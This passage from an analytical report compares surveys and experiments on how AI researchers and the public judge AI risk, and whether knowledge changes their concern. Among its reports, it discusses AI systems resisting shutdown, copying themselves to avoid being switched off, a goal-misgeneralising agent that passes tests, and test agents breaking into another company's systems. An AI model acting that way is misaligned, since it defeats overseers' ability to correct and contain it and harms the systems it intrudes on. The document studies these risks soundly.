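When participants rated the nine statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages didn't differ clearly in their effects. Field takes this as a sign that the experts held settled worldviews. The study may have been too small to detect an effect, since only 87 people reached the last part, or about 22 for each passage.

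Some of the written comments look like informed disagreement. One reader objected to forecasts that extend a line on a graph, writing that by the same reasoning, transistors would eventually shrink below the shortest length that has any meaning in physics. Someone with this objection wouldn't necessarily change their mind after learning the definition of instrumental convergence.

### What worries researchers most

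The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a much larger survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and the survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

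In the survey, 3,718 people answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read the answers and sorted them into about 50 categories. The table shows the largest categories, with the ones closest to loss of control at the bottom.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9 |
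| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1 |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4 |
| General effects on society | 5.2 |
| Hype | 5.1 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0 |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6 |
| Disempowerment, meaning loss of human agency or purpose | 1.0 |

The ranking depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the answers. Combined, the last five categories add up to 12% and would rank above malicious use. Their true combined share is probably lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories and some people who mentioned advanced AI may not have feared losing control of it. At least 88% of the answers were therefore about something other than loss of control or extinction. Nearly 25% mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, if those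 categories are also combined.

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind, but many researchers evidently expect very capable systems and still worry most about what people will do with them. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to worry most about hype (2% versus 10%).

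The team expects people who wanted to answer such questions to differ from those who didn't. Only people who read English could take part, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents who worked in companies were more likely than the rest to think the public worries too much about AI.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In the first survey, 352 researchers considered the long-run effects of AI that could outperform people at every task. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction was 5% (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

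*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the results of the third wave, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. In one version of the main question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question in its own survey.

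AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 wave and the UCL survey both had more respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, summarises the method and results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

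The median doubled, but this exaggerates the change in opinion. AI Impacts reported that in 2023, between a third and a half of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the wording. In December 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half answer 10% or more. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

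The answers are also very spread out. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that in the 2024 wave a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair if the aim is a single number a government could plan around. But the same figures show that about three-quarters of respondents put the chance at 1% or more, which means few were confident they could ignore it.

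Critics have other objections to these surveys. O’Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if their expertise let them see the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain they are. They also note that AI Impacts itself focuses on existential risk. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to extinction forecasts in general because nobody can test them.

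The surveys' other forecasts give some grounds for doubt. In 2023, the median researcher gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave the automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2116. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The 2024 wave still had a 56-year gap (2042 and 2098), which AI Impacts couldn't fully explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as evidence that wording strongly affects what experts predict.

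Replying to criticism of its method, AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that these came in four versions. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. The estimate of extinction risk is therefore much less sensitive to wording than the estimates of automation dates, at least for the wordings AI Impacts tried. Researchers can be consistent and still be wrong, however, so this doesn't answer Khlaaf's objection, and the survey is better evidence of what they believe than of what will happen.

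It is also uncertain whether the nine in ten researchers who didn't reply share the views of those who did. In 2023 AI Impacts found similar response rates across most groups of researchers, but it couldn't compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't. The replies could be biased in either direction. Researchers interested in catastrophic risk may be more likely to reply, but according to the review of forecasting methods, such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

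AI Impacts' sample probably under-represents staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws from. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from such companies and from universities, who disagreed about both the risks and the timing of self-improving AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His figure is similar to the median from December 2024, but the general question in that survey had no deadline,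 so his estimate implies a much more urgent danger.

### Why 3%, 5% and 77% are compatible

The three numbers measure different things. The 3% is the share of researchers whose biggest worry is existential risk. The 5% is the median probability researchers gave in 2023. The 77% is the share who agree with a statement about what researchers should care about.

One person can easily fit all three. Suppose Tomasz trains models to find tumours in chest X-rays. He thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or something equally bad. He is nearly certain that criminals will use it to defraud people like his parents, and he has already seen a hospital buy a model that didn't work on its patients. When asked what worries him most, he writes "misuse". He also agrees that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because 5% is a high chance of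 something that bad.

Many researchers must resemble Tomasz in this respect. In 2023 at least half of AI Impacts' respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, while at most 12% of the UCL answers concerned loss of control or extinction. If the two groups had similar views, at least 38% would put the chance at 5% or more but name a different worry first. Similarly, 27% of American voters told pollsters that extinction was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

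The statement that 77% agreed with requires even less commitment. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could still want colleagues to think about it, much as engineers plan for floods they don't expect. "Catastrophic" may also mean something short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. The statement is about researchers in general, so people can agree with it without being worried themselves or doing anything about the risk.

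IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned 272 specialists in AI, policy and governance over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Yet when the same experts named their top three concerns, no more than 26.8% of them chose any one risk. The study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, losses of $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy across a whole civilisation. That threshold is much lower than extinction, so the probabilities are not comparable with those from AI Impacts, but the results confirm that experts can think a risk substantial without ranking it first.

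A small poll shows a similar mixture of views. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Most still thought that the main dangers came from how people use AI and its effects on society, and 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

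Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in what appears to be the same poll favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The poll had only 103 respondents, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, before accounting for any self-selection. None of the earlier surveys had the same questions, so the poll can't show whether the summer's incidents changed researchers' minds.

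### How researchers differ from the public

Researchers expect far more good from AI than the public does. To compare the two, O'Donovan and colleagues reused questions from 2023 surveys of the UK public, including one by the Office for National Statistics. They found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. The widest gap was over whether AI could improve people's lives at all. Among the public, 36% didn't think it could, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

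The public and researchers agreed much more about possible harms. Both chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three main ones. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while researchers chose less contact between people.

Researchers and the public also seem to agree about how companies should get the text and images they use to train AI. 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers said that companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37% of the UK public. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about 49% of both the public and academics wanted explicit permission. The groups differed more over whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions, which mattered more to the public.

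These comparisons are approximate because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered about a year after the public did. The UCL team found that researchers in the UK didn't differ much from the others on major issues, which removes one possible explanation for the gaps.

In a 2025 study summarised by the UCL team, Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with a public sample. They used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers.

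| Group | AI scientists (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: sees high risks and high benefits | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Ambiguous | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Positive | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Sceptical | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 3.1 |

The largest group of scientists saw both great danger and great promise, and AI Impacts found the same in 2023. Of its respondents, 68% thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of that 68% put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. These two beliefs are consistent, just as a patient can expect an operation to succeed and still fear a 5% chance of dying in it. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, nevertheless called the results full of contradictions.

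According to the UCL team's summary of the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, the 1,013 American AI experts surveyed were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

Surveys have found the public more worried than experts about the results of AI, but this doesn't seem to be because the public expects faster progress. On at least one measure, it expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions from April and May 2026 of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median member of the public said 2037, and people with a record of accurate forecasts said 2028.

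Beliefs about extinction are harder to compare. In a poll of six Western countries on 13–15 September 2026, an average of 12% of people said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. AI Impacts found that 26% of researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 25% or more. The surveys were nearly two years apart, and the poll offered verbal descriptions while AI Impacts asked for a number, so the results don't show which group is more alarmed.

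When the UCL team asked AI researchers an open question about their greatest worry, 5.4% of the answers named the public's understanding of AI, more than named existential risk. One researcher in this group worried that people don't recognise current AI as statistics under a fancy name. Another researcher, whose answer the team counted under hype instead, wanted people to know roughly how AI works, as they do with a washing machine.

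Similar shares of researchers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The evidence only partly supports these beliefs. Americans did badly on questions about how chatbots work, but the British public picked the same three main harms as the researchers. Knowing computer science doesn't by itself make someone familiar with every kind of risk, since 70% of the academics in Field's survey had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

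## Whether learning more changes how worried people are

In Field's survey, AI researchers who knew more about the theory behind loss of control were slightly more worried about it. Field suggests that many of the others have not come across the arguments. If that is right, hearing the arguments should worry them. The deficit model predicts that the public will instead become less worried as they learn how AI works.

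The best way to test either claim would be to give information to people chosen at random and then, preferably some weeks later, compare their concern with that of people who didn't get it. Few studies come close to this.

### Four explanations for one correlation

Suppose Ines trains speech-recognition models. She knows what instrumental convergence means, and she worries that people will lose control of AI. There are at least four ways in which someone like her could end up in a survey:

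- Learning raised her concern. She read a paper on why an AI system might resist being switched off, and it convinced her.
- Concern led her to learn. A news story frightened her, and she looked up the theory afterwards.
- Something else caused both. She enjoys long abstract arguments, so she reads more of them than her colleagues do and also finds them more persuasive.
- The survey recruited her from a worried group. She took part in a safety fellowship, and the researcher emailed everyone who had been on it.

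If the sample included enough people like Ines, any of these would produce Field's correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term and calling catastrophic risks overstated. That correlation means the two answers share 5% of their variation (−0.23 squared). If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average familiarity would be less dismissive of the risks than average, compared with 43% of the rest. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.05 and −0.40.

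A bigger survey would narrow that range, but even a correlation of −0.9 wouldn't show whether Ines's reading or her worry came first. Only an experiment could show that, and Field's small experiment found no clear effect.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the risk of extinction from AI. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

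*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

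| How much they had heard or read before | People | Moved up (%) | Stayed (%) | Moved down (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 52 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 75 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all. Newcomers moved most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, but that is a small group. Even if experts were as likely to move up as people who had read a great deal, about one in twelve groups of ten would have nobody who moved up.

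The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour in a room where everyone is discussing extinction and then being asked the same question again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to give a higher number, though the survey was anonymous. Both men took part in the event, and Soares presented the argument of his own book.

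The survey also recorded answers in ranges, so a move from 59% to 61% would have crossed into the next range and counted as a rise of 20 points. It asked about prior familiarity only after the event. An attendee who had just heard several unfamiliar arguments might therefore have rated her prior familiarity lower than she would have beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

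The main problem with using this study to test Field's suggestion is that hardly any of the audience were the unconcerned people Field has in mind. Attendees arrived putting the risk at about 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

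Before the event, attendees who had read a lot about the risk gave estimates similar to those of attendees who had read little. That seems to count against the idea that reading causes concern, but it may only reflect who chose to attend. People who know little about AI risk probably wouldn't spend an evening on it unless something had already worried them.

### Experiments with the public

Larger experiments have used people who didn't choose to attend a talk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people different portrayals of AI's risks. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, more than 10,000 people in the US and UK took part in three online experiments. After apocalyptic warnings, participants said they were more worried about catastrophes, at least for a while, but they remained more worried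 about harms that AI already causes.

Counterarguments may reverse the effect. AI Impacts tested arguments about AI risk on roughly 570 people, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Without counterarguments, participants' estimates of existential risk rose by 1.3% on average, but when they also read counterarguments, they lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Both the first estimates and the size of the changes depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, which is a concern for anyone measuring small changes. An AI model wrote PulseAugur's summary, so the exact figures need checking.

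These results make it hard to say how learning more would affect concern in general. Someone who reads only the case for alarm and someone who also reads the replies to it both learn something, but their views may end up further apart than when they started.

The topic of a message also matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Because the test was about what moves people to act, this result doesn't show that people disbelieved the messages about existential risk.

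### What AI researchers say when they hear the arguments

Vael Gates, who works on bringing researchers into AI safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

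The researchers were split on both. Some common objections to the first argument were:

- Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI.
- People will test systems before releasing them and catch the faults.
- Designers won't give a system an objective that leads to this kind of behaviour.
- Humans have alignment problems with one another too, which gives an idea of how bad the problem can get.
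- An AI system doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to be safe enough.

Researchers' objections to the second argument were mostly that designers could choose an objective that gives a system no reason to resist, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor it.

A researcher who says that testing will catch the faults has understood the argument and has a reply to it. The reply may be wrong, as with the coin-collecting agent, which would have passed every test until somebody moved the coin. But explaining the argument again wouldn't answer her objection. She would need evidence about how well tests predict what a system does after its release.

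About 22% of interviewees thought people would never build AGI, usually because they couldn't see current progress leading there. Arguments about how such a system would behave hardly mattered to them. But by the end of the interview, nine of the 30 people who had said AGI would never arrive had estimated when it might. Perhaps some of them had never thought about the question for long, so talking about it for an hour could change their answer.

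Seventeen researchers said misuse concerned them more than misaligned AGI, and 11 said humanity faces bigger dangers. Many thought that governments, companies or other researchers were already dealing with the problem or soon would be. Gates proposed telling them how small and poorly funded the safety community is, which a researcher might not know even after learning all of the technical arguments.

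Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is better evidence of lasting change than the Harvard survey, which ended the same night. But the 51% doesn't show which way their beliefs changed, and people may overstate the effect of a long, friendly conversation when the interviewer writes to ask about it.

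Gates also asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their mind, so the share for the whole group is probably lower.

Field later used the interviews to write survey questions. Claude, an AI model, extracted the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, and Field turned the most common ones into the nine statements that experts rated. The 43% of experts who agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated were endorsing an objection that other researchers had raised after hearing the case for concern.

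### Which readings researchers prefer

Researchers might worry more about AI risk if someone explained it in their own style. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns describe a pilot study in which 28 researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety, including essays and recorded talks, on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were.

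The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in machine learning. An essay by Jacob Steinhardt on different ways of thinking about future AI ranked first. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard ranked second to last, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on the existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. Readers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and appeals to fear. They asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers.

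Gates and Burns note that people in effective altruism, a movement that has done much to promote AI safety, tend to like Carlsmith's and Cotra's pieces. Writing that persuades people who are already worried may therefore put off the colleagues they want to reach.

The ranking is rough. Everyone went through the pieces in the same order and could see who had written them. The second-placed piece was a talk by Gates, who was running the study. Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 out of 7 for how much people liked it and Gates's averaged 5.4, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

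The ratings also don't show whether anyone became more worried. As one commenter pointed out, some of the popular pieces make weaker claims about existential risk, so readers may have liked them because they had less to accept. Field's experiment suggests that people can approve of a piece without being persuaded by it. Participants found Stuart Russell's passage on alignment the most plausible, but it didn't clearly change their views more than the other passages did.

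### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree about AI risk because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The other eleven were specialists concerned about AI. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and debated online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. A journal later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

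At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the concerned group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. Many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused the changes in their forecasts.

Ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain this well, because each group could summarise the other's case well, both during the project and in later surveys. The groups also agreed on some questions where people often assume they differ. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work.

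The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

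This last difference is a good candidate for the third factor in Ines's case. Someone who trusts long chains of reasoning would be more likely both to read about instrumental convergence and to believe it. The correlation would then appear even if reading had no effect on people who distrust such arguments.

The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. Sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, including harms short of extinction, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Many sceptics thought their own estimates of existential risk were worryingly high. Calling them unconcerned would therefore be misleading, even though they thought a catastrophe this century very unlikely.

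The institute also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said demonstrations would sway them more than theory. Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their views, which suggests that people partly take their opinions on AI risk from those around them.

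The discussions ended three years before the incidents of 2026, so they can't show whether sceptics would now accept that such demonstrations had happened. The participants were also unusual, because the organisers chose them for their strong disagreement. The organisers found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. People with such settled views may be the hardest to persuade. A researcher who has never given AI risk much thought might change her mind more easily, as some of Gates's interviewees did.

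### Why people who know less may want AI more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. In one, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test and then said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. Those with lower scores were more willing to let it do the work. However, when the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 said customers who knew more about AI.

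Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. A person who doesn't know how AI can predict whether a joke is funny may imagine that it has a sense of humour, and feel awe. Someone who knows that it matches patterns is less impressed. If they are right, the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation. In a study of 1,006 people, the effect reversed for such tasks, and people who knew more about AI were keener on it.

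People can want to use AI and still worry about it. In another study, of 1,000 people, low scorers were more interested in AI products but also thought AI less capable and were more afraid of its impact on humanity. Based on the study's statistics, test scores had a correlation of about −0.07 with interest and −0.11 with fear. Knowledge therefore accounts for about half a percent of the variation in interest and a little over 1% of the variation in fear. The link was stronger in the study of undergraduates, where the correlation works out at −0.23, the same as Field's.

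Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed one of the seven studies, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. He reproduced the overall result, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds, which included image generators and health apps. For those four, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had about a third lower odds of having used a tool. For writing assistants, the odds were almost the same at every score.

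That second result is less certain. When Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same personal traits as the original study, people with lower scores did report using writing assistants more often. His work also reanalyzes old data, so it can't show whether the original finding would recur with new people. The second result does fit the American surveys in which regular chatbot users knew about as much as everyone else.

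Careless answers could explain part of the pattern. Most participants (65% to 78%, depending on the tool) had never used the less common tools, but someone who ticked boxes at random would probably claim to have used several of them and would also do badly on the test. The effect on writing assistants would be smaller, because about two-thirds of participants really had used them. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both analyses adjusted for general knowledge, on which careless people would also score badly.

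Other research links knowledge of AI to less anxiety and more positive attitudes. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, a survey of 1,482 students, found that those with higher AI literacy tended to be less anxious about AI. The correlation was −0.43, so literacy statistically accounts for about 19% of the variation in anxiety. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a study of trainee teachers, found that literacy was linked directly to positive attitudes but linked to negative attitudes only indirectly, through anxiety.

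Such studies often measure confidence rather than knowledge. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy*, for example, used statements like "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence". Confident people will tend to agree with that statement and to report less anxiety, regardless of how much they know. This may be why some of these correlations are much stronger than the −0.11 that Tully and colleagues' test implies for fear.

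*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes that people familiar with a particular use of AI tend to view it more positively, while the evidence on AI literacy is mixed. It also cites research in which people familiar with a task were less willing to let AI take it over. An experienced translator who knows little about AI may have better reasons to worry about AI translation than a programmer who has never translated anything.

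### One standard for researchers and the public

Researchers who know more safety theory tend to be more worried about AI, while members of the public who know more about how AI works tend to be less afraid. Both correlations can hold because they involve different kinds of knowledge.

Field's −0.23 does not prove that ignorance makes researchers complacent, nor does the −0.43 among nursing students prove that ignorance makes people afraid. Worry may instead affect how much people learn. A worried researcher may seek out safety papers, while a nursing student who fears AI may avoid it and so learn little about it.

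Experiments don't settle either claim. Field's experiment with researchers was too small to do so. Experiments with the public show that warnings can raise concern, but none tested whether teaching people how AI works reduces their fear. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) comes closest. It randomly assigned participants to see a short warning or none before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. The warning helped people resist, so a small amount of AI literacy can change how they respond to AI. But the study measured people's beliefs about the topic discussed and their trust in AI, and someone can trust a chatbot less without being more worried about AI in general.

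The strong versions of both claims fail because there are well-informed people on both sides. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed heard the arguments and had replies to them, and the sceptical forecasters remained sceptical after a median of 80 hours' work, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain every case of unconcern. Technical understanding evidently doesn't remove fear either, since AI researchers understand how these systems work far better than the public does, and in December 2024 about half of those who answered AI Impacts' survey still put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more.

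Weaker versions of both claims could still be true of people who have thought little about the subject. The evidence is somewhat better for the claim about the arguments for AI risk, because newcomers at Harvard changed their views more than anyone else and some of Gates's interviewees revised theirs as they talked. The evidence that learning how AI works calms people down consists only of correlations, and the one based on a test of knowledge rather than self-assessment is very small.

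## How public debate spreads or blocks concern about safety

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An event like this can change how people build or regulate AI, but only if journalists cover it and people notice. Some of those people then have to decide that the danger is real, rank it above other problems, and put pressure on a company, a lawmaker or a profession.

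Three other cases help show where this chain breaks. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A rise in concern after an event doesn't by itself show that the event caused it, because other news arrives in the same weeks. For example, the letter and the Hugging Face attack came in the same month, so a monthly poll can't separate their effects.

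### Coverage and attention

Leading AI scientists and company heads signed a 2023 statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* says this was apparently the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for existential risk. Its evidence comes from Google Trends, which measures a search term's popularity relative to its own peak or to other terms. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the statement came out. The UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them.

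Stories about individual deaths drew far more searches. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times, each time during news coverage of people who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The last and largest peak, in August 2025, followed reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero even after the 2023 statement, rose at the same time. People who searched for "AI suicide" that month were almost certainly reacting to the news. It is less certain that the news also caused the rise in "AI regulation" searches, because the only evidence is the timing, and the paper warns that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting action. The data end in September 2025, so they can't show how the book or the events of 2026 affected searches.

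There is less evidence on how much journalists wrote. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of UK headlines in which alarmist coverage of AI often had existential themes. This finding describes the tone of coverage but doesn't show whether the number of stories rose after a particular statement or book.

By September 2026, many more people seemed to be paying attention. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who had only glanced at a headline could say yes, so fewer people could probably have explained what the companies wanted. The question was about the companies' appeals, not the employees' letter. The two are easy to confuse because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a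 slowdown that month in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

### From attention to belief

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 that November. YouGov (2025) reports two later results.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46 |
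| 20 November 2023 | 43 |
| March 2025 | 37 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43 |

The extinction statement came out between the first two polls, but concern fell by three points, only slightly more than chance would explain. The polls rule out a large, lasting rise, but concern may have gone up in June 2023 and come down again by November. The April figure may also have been high because the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development only days earlier.

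YouGov found that concern rose by six points between March and June 2025, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. If it had polled in March and October instead, and concern had stayed at its June level, the book would have looked like the cause.

At the Harvard event described earlier, an hour with one of the book's authors moved some of the audience, but few people hear the argument that way, and many are more likely to encounter it alongside replies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), for example, challenges each link in the book's argument, from an "intelligence explosion" to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. When AI Impacts tested warnings and counterarguments on the public, it found that counterarguments can cancel a warning's effect.

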